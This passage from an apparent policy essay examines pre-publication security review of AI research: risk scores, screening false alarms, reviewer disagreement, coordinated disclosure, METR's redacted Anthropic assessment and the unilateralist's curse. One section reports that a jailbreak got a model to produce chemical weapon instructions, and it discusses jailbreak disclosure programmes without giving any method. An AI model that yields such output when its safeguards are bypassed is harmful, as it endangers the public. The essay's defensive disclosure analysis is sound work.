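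No real reviewer has numbers like these. The benefits of a paper are especially hard to measure in the same units as the harm from fraud or a cyberattack. The arithmetic is still useful for finding which uncertain facts would change the decision.

### Scoring risks

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that peer reviewers score a paper's risks numerically. The non-profit drew on two workshops it held with Partnership on AI. A conference or journal would list specific risks and weight each by how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer would score the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply each score by the risk's weight and add up the results. The organisers would then average the reviewers' totals. A paper with an average above a set threshold might face rejection, stricter conditions or further review by outside experts.

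This would be quick and would let most papers through without extra work, but averages can hide the most important opinion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a paper carries one grave risk with a weight of 10. Four reviewers score the risk's likelihood at 0 and the only specialist scores it at 5, so the paper's average weighted score is 10. Another paper has five minor risks, each with a weight of 2, and every reviewer scores each of them at 3, so its average is 30. A threshold of 20 would flag the second paper and clear the first. Sending a paper to experts whenever one reviewer gives a grave risk a high score would avoid this, but would cause more false alarms.

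The score also leaves out the defensive half of the offence-defence balance. It does not count the benefit to defenders or the possibility of a fix, so both columns of the worked example could receive the same total. Multiplying the ratings treats a likelihood of 4 as twice a likelihood of 2, which is not necessarily true. A fixed list also covers only the risks its writers thought of.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute acknowledged that its method could rate dangerous work as low-risk. It thought there were too many papers to hold each one to a stricter standard, and suggested that publishers track false positives and adjust the method in response. False negatives would be harder to track, because nobody may ever connect a crime with the paper that made it possible.

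Two of the institute's other ideas fit security review poorly. To prevent bias, it suggested that publishers keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection, but attackers could use that list to find dangerous research. It also thought strict rules were unlikely to create a "black market" for rejected research, because researchers need recognised publications for their careers. In machine learning, though, a preprint is enough to earn credit.

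Reviewers can also assess danger without adding up a score. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) suggested considering how great the harm could be, how soon it could happen, how hard the knowledge is to obtain, how much skill it takes and whether anyone would notice the misuse. These criteria overlap with the offence-defence factors on the attackers' side but cover defenders less.

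*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring a committee to complete and sign a written form before it restricts anything. The committee would state who could misuse the work and how, how plausible and serious the harm is, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. It would also record how much the authors may disclose and a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. Any missing part would count as a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee would publish its basic reasons and disclose that it had restricted something, but would not publish the dangerous content.

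A form like this seems better suited to voluntary review than a score, because authors can respond to a specific concern more easily than to a total of 27. If they read that "fraudsters could use the released model", for example, they can reply that they don't plan to release it. The review date also keeps people from forgetting about a temporary restriction and leaving it in place permanently.

### The arithmetic of rare hazards

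Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when dangerous papers are rare. Suppose that 10 papers in 100,000 are dangerous. Nobody knows the real number, and it would depend on where the reviewer set the threshold. A screen that caught 90% of the dangerous papers would find 9. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 99,990, it would produce about 2,000 false alarms, and about one in 223 flagged papers would be dangerous.

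If the screen's flag were enough to delay a paper, about 2,000 groups would wait for no reason, and many of them would not submit again. A second stage of review would greatly reduce these needless delays. Suppose experts read the flagged papers and are as accurate as the screen, catching 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest.

| Stage | Dangerous papers | Harmless papers | Share that are dangerous |
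|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10 | 99,990 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flagged by the screen | 9 | about 2,000 | 1 in 223 |
| Flagged again by experts | about 8 | about 40 | 1 in 6 |

The experts would read about 2,000 papers. At two hours each, that is a year's work for two or three people, while reading all 100,000 would take well over a hundred people. About 40 harmless papers would still lead to an unnecessary request, but a reviewer could talk to each paper's authors.

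The expert review can't recover the dangerous paper that the first screen missed, and it misses another. The first screen should therefore flag papers more readily than the experts do. The calculation also assumes that the experts and the screen make different mistakes. If the experts tend to misjudge the same harmless papers as the screen, and wrongly flag 20% of those it passes on to them, 400 false alarms remain and only about one flagged paper in 50 is dangerous.

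Voluntary submission can also raise the share of flagged papers that are dangerous, because authors have in effect done the first stage of screening themselves. Suppose worried authors submit just 500 papers, 5 of them dangerous. The same single screen would then flag 4 or 5 dangerous papers and about 10 harmless ones, so nearly a third of its flags would be correct. But the reviewer would never see the other 5 dangerous papers.

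### How well people and AI systems find dangerous papers

The assumed rates of 90% and 2% are roughly what AI can achieve on an easier task. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* tested a language model that selected studies for a medical review of blood-thinning drugs. Out of 370 records, the model found 86% of the relevant ones and excluded 99% of the rest. Few records were relevant, so the true value of the 86% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 97%. The task was also easier than judging danger because the model had written criteria for what to include, and there are no agreed criteria for what makes a paper dangerous.

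O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage screen much closer to security review. To find biology text to exclude from their models' training data, they first searched documents for 6,178 technical terms. Any document containing at least two went to a small AI classifier, which judged its content. In tests, the keyword search caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets. Those tests were generous, because more than a third of the documents in the harder one were targets. If only one document in 10,000 were a target, nearly every flagged document would be a false positive.

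In the specialised material from the last part of training, the keyword search alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the second-stage classifier cut this to 4.96%, or to 2.02% with a less strict setting. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much, which makes sense for training data because discarding a document doesn't stop anyone from publishing it. A reviewer of papers would have to be much more selective.

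How strict to make a screen is a matter of judgement, and the choice can greatly change how many papers it flags. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applied a keyword filter to CORD-19, a large collection of papers on coronaviruses. The filter removed 0.46% of records at its mildest setting, 20.87% at the middle one and 70.40% at the strictest. A keyword search cannot easily separate vaccine research from dangerous work in a field where almost every paper mentions a virus.

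Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tried to define the dangerous part of biology more narrowly by separating a very small set of topics that could lead to catastrophe from wider dual-use biomedical research and from related biology that is safe to discuss. They designed these sets to test which questions AI models refuse to answer. Some models freely gave out high-risk information, while others refused harmless scientific questions. A reviewer who screened papers with such a model could expect both kinds of mistake, though a similarly narrow list for AI research would at least provide specific topics to look for.

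AI systems are weaker at finer judgements. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found that several models could distinguish articles that experts had recommended from those they had not, but were much worse at distinguishing several levels of quality. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026), Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues had three models rate possible misuses of published research. The models gave largely similar ratings for how harmful each misuse would be, but very different overall ratings. The researchers concluded that people must make the final assessment. They tested models from 2025, and current ones may do better. For now, the evidence favours using AI for the first stage and experts for the second.

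Experts disagree too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same 882 papers without telling either about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been less than one paper, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Even so, most of the papers flagged by one committee would not have been flagged if only the other had reviewed them.

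Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found a similar pattern at ICLR, where reviewers flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions on ethical grounds. In most of the 25 cases whose histories they read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. A system that required a majority would have ignored most of these warnings. As at NeurIPS, the flags covered every kind of ethical problem, and reviewers might agree more about security.

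The best evidence on specialists' judgment comes from biology. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) recruited 18 people with experience of judging dual-use research and 49 students. Each participant rated up to four real student projects, using questions adapted from US government guidance. The experts' risk ratings varied as much as the students', and for two projects they covered four of the five points on the scale. On average, two experts who assessed the same project agreed on only about 60% of the possible safety measures. For measures less drastic than changing or stopping the project, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

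The government's guidance did not seem to help students much. They rated each project before and after working through its questions, and on average their ratings did not change. This is discouraging for anyone who expects a framework or form to improve reviewers' judgement, although Greene and colleagues did not run the same test on the experts.

Such disagreement matters even when a panel makes the decision, because whether anyone raises the possibility of stopping the work may depend on who is on the panel. Two of eight experts wanted to stop a project that would use insects to spread protective viruses among crops. If a quarter of all experts agree with them, the chance that a random panel of five includes none who do is about 24% (0.75⁵). For another project, which only one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51%.

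Greene and colleagues think they may have overstated the problem, because they chose borderline projects and the experts worked alone and could not ask the project teams for more information. A reviewer who talks to authors and colleagues should do better. Greene and colleagues recommend that panel members form their opinions privately and share them before any discussion, so that a confident or senior person does not sway the others. They also suggest giving reviewers basic facts about who might misuse research, which many biologists, and presumably many AI researchers, do not know.

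All the studies of human reviewers measured agreement, not accuracy. Reviewers can mostly agree and still be wrong, for example when only one of them recognizes a real danger. Measuring accuracy would require a collection of papers known to have caused harm and a comparable collection known to have caused none. These would be very hard to assemble, especially for withheld papers.

### Whether anyone can foresee the harm

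A more basic objection is that nobody can know when a result is published what others will do with it. The harm may come years later, after many researchers have improved the method. Hagendorff accepts that the damage done by a technology can rarely be traced to a single paper. Research on generating images, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that reviewers should judge the line of research a paper belongs to, including the models and methods likely to follow from it. GPT-2's users could not easily control what it wrote about, and some people dismissed its danger for that reason. Within months, however, other researchers had built models, including Grover, that could write an article to fit a given headline. A reviewer who considered only GPT-2's weaknesses would have missed this fairly predictable development.

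Almost any line of AI research could eventually lead to something harmful. Hashemi and colleagues found possible misuses for well-intentioned papers in all five areas of language research that they examined. A reviewer who objected to every such line would object to most of the field. The reviewer therefore has to judge how much a particular paper brings the harm closer, which critics say nobody can predict.

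A more modest defence is that some harms are predictable, and a review can be useful even if it catches only those. Hagendorff thinks that researchers regularly publish findings whose abuse anyone could have anticipated. For example, Brundage and colleagues singled out voice copying in 2018, and criminals were using it by the following year. But OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were largely unconfirmed, which is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. People may be better at predicting what kind of misuse will occur than when it will start or how common it will be.

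When a reviewer is unsure whether a paper is dangerous, a short delay is usually safer, because nobody can undo publication. That argument could justify delaying almost any paper, so the reviewer should be able to say what information would settle the question and when it should arrive.

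## Who reviews, and what they can ask of authors

The reviewer might be a government agency, an independent panel of scientists, a journal or conference, or a board inside the authors' own laboratory. A request to delay a paper can sound reasonable from a reviewer who knows what criminals can already do, but suspicious if the reviewer's employer would profit from the delay.

### Four kinds of reviewer

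| Reviewer | Special knowledge | Secrecy | Main interests | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Intelligence about hostile states and criminals | Strong, and covers its own reasons | National security, which may include spying | Fast for an alarming paper, uncertain for others |
| Independent panel | The science and where it may lead | Depends on members keeping their agreements | The public and the members' own field | Weeks |
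| Journal or conference | Whether the research is sound | Weak if many volunteers have access | Readers, authors and its own reputation | Months |
| Board inside the laboratory | The code, the model and unpublished follow-up work | As good as the company's own security | The company | Days or weeks |

Agency officials may know that a criminal group already uses a technique, or that a hostile state has tried and failed to develop it. Either fact could settle whether publication would help attackers. But officials often cannot share what they know, so the author has to accept their conclusion without seeing the evidence. An agency may also want a weakness to stay unfixed so that the agency can exploit it. Some cryptographers suspected the NSA of this when it reviewed their papers in the 1980s.

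Independent scientists can usually explain their reasons and can work quickly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed Anthropic's results in about two weeks. However, a private panel relies on non-disclosure agreements, and a court could order it to hand over documents. Independence may also be hard to find in AI. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), held that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess, which would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models. A panel member working on the same problem as the author could also gain from a delay in publication.

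Journals and conferences can make acceptance depend on changes to a paper, while a voluntary review panel can only ask for them. However, the preprint is often already public by the time a journal or conference reviews the paper.

A review board inside the laboratory can read a paper without any copy leaving the company, but its members have the same conflicts of interest as any company reviewer.

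### Catastrophic Risk Review Boards

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI laboratories set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards. Each board would include at least one person from the laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams, and could consult outsiders.

In their example, a paper's authors send it to five volunteers from these teams. The volunteers read the abstract, skim the relevant parts and decide whether to exempt the paper. If they don't exempt it, they read it in full, consider the short-term and long-term consequences, and write to the laboratory's leaders. The volunteers can recommend publishing, not publishing, or publishing a modified version, such as one that omits certain details of how a model was trained.

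Authors might also fill in a questionnaire on possible misuse, effects on competition between laboratories, and alternatives to full publication. Wasil and colleagues warned that the questionnaire could create a false sense of safety if people treated it as a formality or used it to justify a decision they had already made.

They expected the workload to be small. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and at the publication rates of the time they thought a board would need to review only three to ten decisions in full. They suggested limiting each review to about two weeks. They also wanted researchers to consult the board while planning a project, particularly before a large training run.

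The proposal lets each laboratory choose whether its board's decisions are binding or only advisory. Either way, a board member who knows that the laboratory's leaders are eager to publish may fear retaliation for objecting. Wasil and colleagues wanted leaders to support the board openly and take its decisions seriously, but that remedy relies on the same people the member may fear.

The board would consider the company's interests as well as catastrophic risk. This might make companies more willing to adopt such a board, but it would not reassure outsiders who suspect commercial motives. Wasil and colleagues suggested that an external organisation might eventually run the board. Its members would then have less to fear from the company's managers, but they would probably know less about the company's unpublished work.

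### What a reviewer can request

The mildest request is to publish the paper with defences added. The voice-copying paper might come with a detector for copied voices, or with advice to banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Adding a defence takes authors extra work, perhaps in a subject they do not know well. The defence fails if nobody adopts it, or if attackers can use the published detector to test their recordings until one passes.

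A delay does little harm if nobody else is working on the problem, but it can leave a doctoral student without a publication needed for a job application. The delay fails if nobody uses the time to prepare, or if a rival group publishes first.

Redaction lets authors publish on time and claim the discovery, but other researchers cannot fully check the result, and peer reviewers may mark the paper down for that. Redaction fails when a skilled reader can fill the gap, and a conspicuous gap may even show an attacker where to look. A reviewer could test a redaction by asking a trusted expert, or a capable AI model on a secure computer, to reconstruct the missing part from the shortened paper.

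A stronger measure is managed access, in which the authors publish the general result but give the sensitive details only to people who have passed a check and agreed to conditions. For the voice paper, these people might be bank fraud teams and researchers who build detectors. Applicants prove their identity, explain why they need the material and promise not to pass it on. The authors can then send them files or, more safely, let them use the model on a server that records what they do.

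METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described similar controls on its own staff. Only researchers working on an unreleased model's evaluation can see the model's output. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is.

Somebody has to check applicants and answer their questions, possibly long after the project's funding ends. Careful checks may also favour well-known institutions over honest researchers nobody on the project has heard of. The risk of a leak grows with every recipient. If each one had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and 39% with fifty.

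Authors who withhold a paper completely lose the publication and usually the credit too. Wasil and colleagues proposed an encrypted private repository to reduce the loss of credit. Authors would store a dated copy of the paper there, with a short statement of why they had not published it. If another team published a similar result, the authors would release their paper and the statement. If nobody did within a set time, the authors could choose to publish.

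Scientists have long used tricks of this kind. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv*, which he later revealed stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force". Authors today can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can practically work out the paper from the hash, but anyone who later receives the paper can repeat the calculation to confirm that it is the same file.

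Even so, the authors would probably share citations with the team that published first, and someone would have to judge whether the two results were similar enough. Withholding fails when others make the same discovery and publish it or use it secretly. If they use it secretly, defenders may be worse off because nobody warned them.

### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Software security has a well-tested practice called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher first reports a weakness privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed delay.

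Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and reports it privately to the browser's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. If the maker does not reply, or if the flaw affects several companies' products, the researcher can ask a coordinator to help. One coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports since 1988.

The maker confirms the flaw, estimates its severity and writes a patch. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The maker then releases the patch with a public notice. The researcher receives credit and publishes the details, sometimes after a further delay to give users time to install the patch.

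The best-known deadline for fixing a flaw is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make it standard. The CERT Coordination Center has traditionally allowed 45 days. If the maker has not fixed the flaw by the deadline, the researcher can publish anyway, which gives even a reluctant maker a reason to fix it.

The software model works best for AI research that exposes a weakness in a particular product, because the developer can use the delay to fix it. No company can patch the problem described in the paper on copying voices, so there may be no obvious point at which a paper like that becomes safe to publish.

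### Adapting disclosure to AI

Even then the fit is imperfect, as *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains. AI models make mistakes even when they work as intended, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, while a report of an easy way around the filter is valuable. Fixing the problem may require retraining the model. Many companies also run models on their own servers, where users cannot see the model's version, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a problem after the fix.

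Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process called coordinated flaw disclosure. It would cover any unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and scope that the developer sets out in a model card, a standard document that describes a model. Adjudicators would decide whether a report was valid. Without them, a developer could dismiss a real flaw by claiming that the system was performing within normal limits, using statistics that nobody else could check. Coordinated flaw disclosure would suit a paper about a flaw in an existing model better than a paper on how to build a new one.

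In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, Joe O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for reporting dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, rather than flaws. A "finder" would report evidence of such an ability to a central "coordinator", which would pass important reports to "defenders" in government and industry to give them as much time as possible before the information became public. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose a coordinator within the US government, and expected that coordinator to receive both voluntary and compulsory reports.

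In one of their two worked examples, which is close to a review of papers, someone improves an open-source biological design tool in a way that makes it noticeably better at designing pathogens. No company can withdraw a tool that anyone can copy, but governments that hear about the improvement early can follow its progress and develop countermeasures.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed experts, who often complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. As a result, companies afraid of being punished for silence might report too much, while others might report too little because they were unsure whether the law would protect them. The researchers also found several disincentives to reporting to government at all. Part of the system they hoped to strengthen ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the compulsory reports.

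The 2026 proposals on jailbreaks (techniques for getting around an AI model's safeguards) concern research that people already publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have no safe way to report the jailbreaks they find. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

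OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But researchers must sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's rules forbid them to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even those it has fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit without signing an agreement, publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company, and report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

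Barton-Cooper and Gleave wanted non-disclosure agreements to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They also proposed an independent clearinghouse to check who was submitting, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, notify all affected laboratories and relevant government bodies at once, and help the researcher publish when the embargo ended.

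Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks, so both would benefit from better treatment of outside testers. Their complaints still seem reasonable, because the companies' own rules confirm the most important one. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers don't have to respond.

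### Deadlines, reasons, appeals and records

In software vulnerability disclosure, the researcher can publish when the deadline passes. Authors who agree to a security review need a similar assurance, or a reviewer could block a paper, even unintentionally, by never answering. For example, authors could be free to publish if the board doesn't respond within two weeks. An extension should require a new reason, such as a software maker's estimate of when a patch will be ready.

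When reviewers give written reasons, authors can answer a specific concern, for example by offering to remove one table, and inconsistent treatment is easier to spot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave objected that AI companies, which have an interest in rating jailbreaks as minor, grade them against standards that submitters cannot see.

An appeal takes account of the disagreement among experts that Greene and colleagues found in biology, but it would be much less useful if the original reviewer decided it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested letting an independent expert reassess a developer's grade. If the developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve that decision and include it in published statistics. Wasil and colleagues would let authors argue for publication when the benefits, for example to safety research, outweighed the risks.

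A public record lets authors judge whether a reviewer deserves their trust before they submit. It could give the number of papers reviewed, the share that received each kind of request, the average wait and how often appeals succeeded. These figures would reveal less than a list of titles, but they could still give away something about individual papers. METR warns its staff that confirming they do *not* have access to something can give away information, because listeners can work out the rest by elimination. A reviewer with only three submissions a year might have to combine several years' figures to avoid exposing details of a particular paper.

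Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Statistics only partly address her concern, because they show how a reviewer behaves but not whether any particular decision was right.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed parts of it. In most pre-publication reviews, the reviewer instead asks the author to remove something.

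METR had unusually deep access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR's staff spent from 12 August to 29 October studying internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and talking to Anthropic's researchers. They did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. The redacted material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions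 without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That can be both a security reason, if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous, and a commercial one, if those developers are competitors. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter to a parliamentary committee. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate others.

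Readers could still see METR's main conclusion and part of the case for it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public figures. On Anthropic's benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

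A sceptic could use those figures to argue that the acceleration was smaller, but could not examine the evidence that had most influenced METR. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing. Its terms gave it the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. Without that right, readers might have thought the benchmark index was the whole argument.

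METR could also correct a misleading impression. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reported that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

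METR's terms have differed between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. When METR reviewed a February 2026 report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A review with no redactions may therefore mean that the company was open, or that the reviewer never examined what the company had left out.

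White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, but refused to give the committee the full text. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne was in effect proposing managed access, which would let the committee examine the evidence without giving it to rival developers, provided nobody leaked it.

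### The reviewer as a target

A reviewer who collects dangerous papers creates a target for theft. A thief could break into one office, where the most dangerous work is already sorted from the rest, instead of having to find and break into a hundred laboratories.

Attackers do target reviewers. METR (2026) reported that in March someone stole a key to its account for public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

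The reviewer's copy gives thieves a second place to steal each paper from, in addition to the authors' computers, which may be less secure than the reviewer's. Suppose that 100 groups each submit one paper a year and that each has a 2% chance of having it stolen. On average, thieves would take two papers a year. If the reviewer keeps every paper and also has a 2% chance of a break-in, the average rises to almost four, and a single break-in could expose all 100.

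Holding fewer papers at a time would reduce that danger. If submissions arrived evenly and the reviewer deleted each one after two weeks, a thief who broke in once would find about four papers. Deletion would protect less against an intruder who stayed undetected and copied papers as they arrived.

METR limits what each person and device can access. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, restricts most services to approved devices, and arranges security tests and audits at least once a year. It also checks the backgrounds of new staff and has them practice handling awkward questions, since people can leak secrets in conversation. These measures cost money, and a panel of volunteers using their own laptops would struggle to match them.

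A repository of withheld papers could be a target for espionage, since several governments might want a new way to break into computers. Wasil and colleagues thought it would carry only marginal risks of leaks or espionage, and pointed to the private repositories where social scientists register their experiments in advance. That comparison understates the risk, because few spies would want an unpublished plan for an economics experiment.

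A reviewer does not need a copy of the most dangerous papers. The authors could keep such a paper on a computer with no internet connection and invite the reviewer to read it there. This would be slow and would limit how many people could give an opinion, but the reviewer would leave with only notes and memories, so no one could steal the paper from them.

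## Why researchers would or would not take part

Authors can foresee the drawbacks of submitting a paper for review: it will come out later, someone may steal or leak it, and the reviewer may ask for changes they don't want. They may never notice the benefits, because if the review prevents a fraud or a break-in, nobody will know which one.

### Costs and benefits for the authors

Review mainly burdens the authors, while most of the benefits go to strangers. If the group with the voice-copying paper agrees to wait, the delay benefits people whom fraudsters would otherwise have called.

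Suppose submitting a paper for review leaves a research group 5 units worse off but saves strangers 20 units of fraud losses on average. Society gains 15 units overall, but the group will submit only if it gives strangers' losses at least a quarter of the weight it gives its own. If the review also brings the group 3 units of benefit, a tenth of the weight is enough. Even modest rewards for authors could therefore bring in many more papers.

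Expert advice is one reward for taking part. Researchers who would otherwise withhold a harmless paper out of caution have the most to gain, because a reviewer can tell them it is safe to publish.

Review can also protect authors from blame. If someone misuses their paper, the authors can show that they asked for advice and followed it. But if they published despite a reviewer's recommendation to delay, the record of that advice would count against them in the press and perhaps in court. Authors who expect unwelcome advice may therefore prefer not to request a review.

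### The cost of delay

Delay is often the biggest drawback of review for researchers, because a rival may publish first. If rivals would find the same result at a steady rate *r* per month, the chance that at least one does so within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance during a two-month delay is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

| Rate at which rivals find the result | Two weeks' delay | Two months' delay | Six months' delay |
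|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a month (an obscure topic) | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 0.1 a month | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.5 a month (a crowded topic) | 22% | 63% | 95% |

Waiting for a reviewer's answer can add more, on average, to authors' risk of being overtaken by other researchers than the reviewer's requests for delay do. Suppose that every review takes two weeks, that the reviewer then asks 5% of authors to wait another two months, and that authors are overtaken at a rate of 0.1 a month while they wait. The average author then has a 5.7% chance of being overtaken. If the reviewer never asked for a delay, the chance would still be 4.9%. If the reviewer still asked for delays but answered within three days, it would be about 2%. Authors can also avoid most of the initial wait by submitting a draft while they finish their experiments.

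AI may be making delay riskier for researchers. If it doubled the speed at which rivals worked, the rate of being overtaken would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per month, and the chance of being overtaken within two months would rise from 18% to 33%.

### The unilateralist's curse

Being overtaken also defeats the purpose of the review, because even if four groups withhold a result, a fifth can post it. The philosophers Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it would do good, the action happens more often than it should, even if all of them care only about the common good.

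Suppose five groups have the same result, publishing it would be a mistake, and each group independently has a 20% chance of publishing. Each group is fairly careful, but one group's mistake is enough to make the result public, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten groups, it is 89%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem at auctions. The highest bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the first group to publish a dangerous result is likely to have underestimated the danger.

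If the five groups voted and published only with a majority in favour, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from 67% to about 6%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce it to almost zero, but would block many good papers. If publication were the right choice and each group had an 80% chance of recognising this, all five would agree only 33% of the time. A review panel that let any one member stop a paper would block good papers for the same reason.

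*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, lists some ways to apply it: the group can decide together, its members can talk to one another before acting, or they can adopt a norm of deferring to the others. Research groups that don't know of one another can't do any of these without help. A reviewer who received the same result from three groups would know about all three, but telling any of them about the others would break a promise of confidentiality. The reviewer could instead ask each group for permission to put it in touch with the others.

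The 67% figure applies only if the groups judge independently, but researchers in one field read the same papers and share many opinions. If all five groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be only 20%, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. A group can also correct for the curse by asking why others with the same result might have kept quiet.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a blunter objection. It argues that acting without everyone's consent usually does more good than harm, and remarks that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else. The first claim is probably right for most research, since scientists often publish things their colleagues think unwise, and science benefits. The curse is a serious problem only when publication would do great harm that nobody could undo, which is a reason to keep security review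 narrow.

### Careful and careless authors

Researchers who already worry about misuse are the most likely to submit a paper, but they are also the most likely to have held it back without a reviewer. Suppose ten groups each have a dangerous paper. Six careful groups submit theirs, and the reviewer persuades them all to delay. The other four, which are less careful, publish without review. The reviewer would count six successes, but if four of the careful groups would have delayed anyway, the review changed the outcome for only two of the ten papers.

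The careless groups matter even more if they have the same result as the careful ones. In the five-group example, suppose that every group that consults the reviewer agrees to withhold the result, and that each of the others still has a 20% chance of publishing it.

| Groups that consult the reviewer | Chance that the result appears |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One | 59% |
| Two | 49% |
| Three | 36% |
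| Four | 20% |
| All five | 0% |

The first group to take part lowers the chance by 8 percentage points, and the last by 20. A new system therefore offers the least protection when it most needs authors to join. Groups that join early accept all the disadvantages of waiting, and much of their restraint may be wasted.

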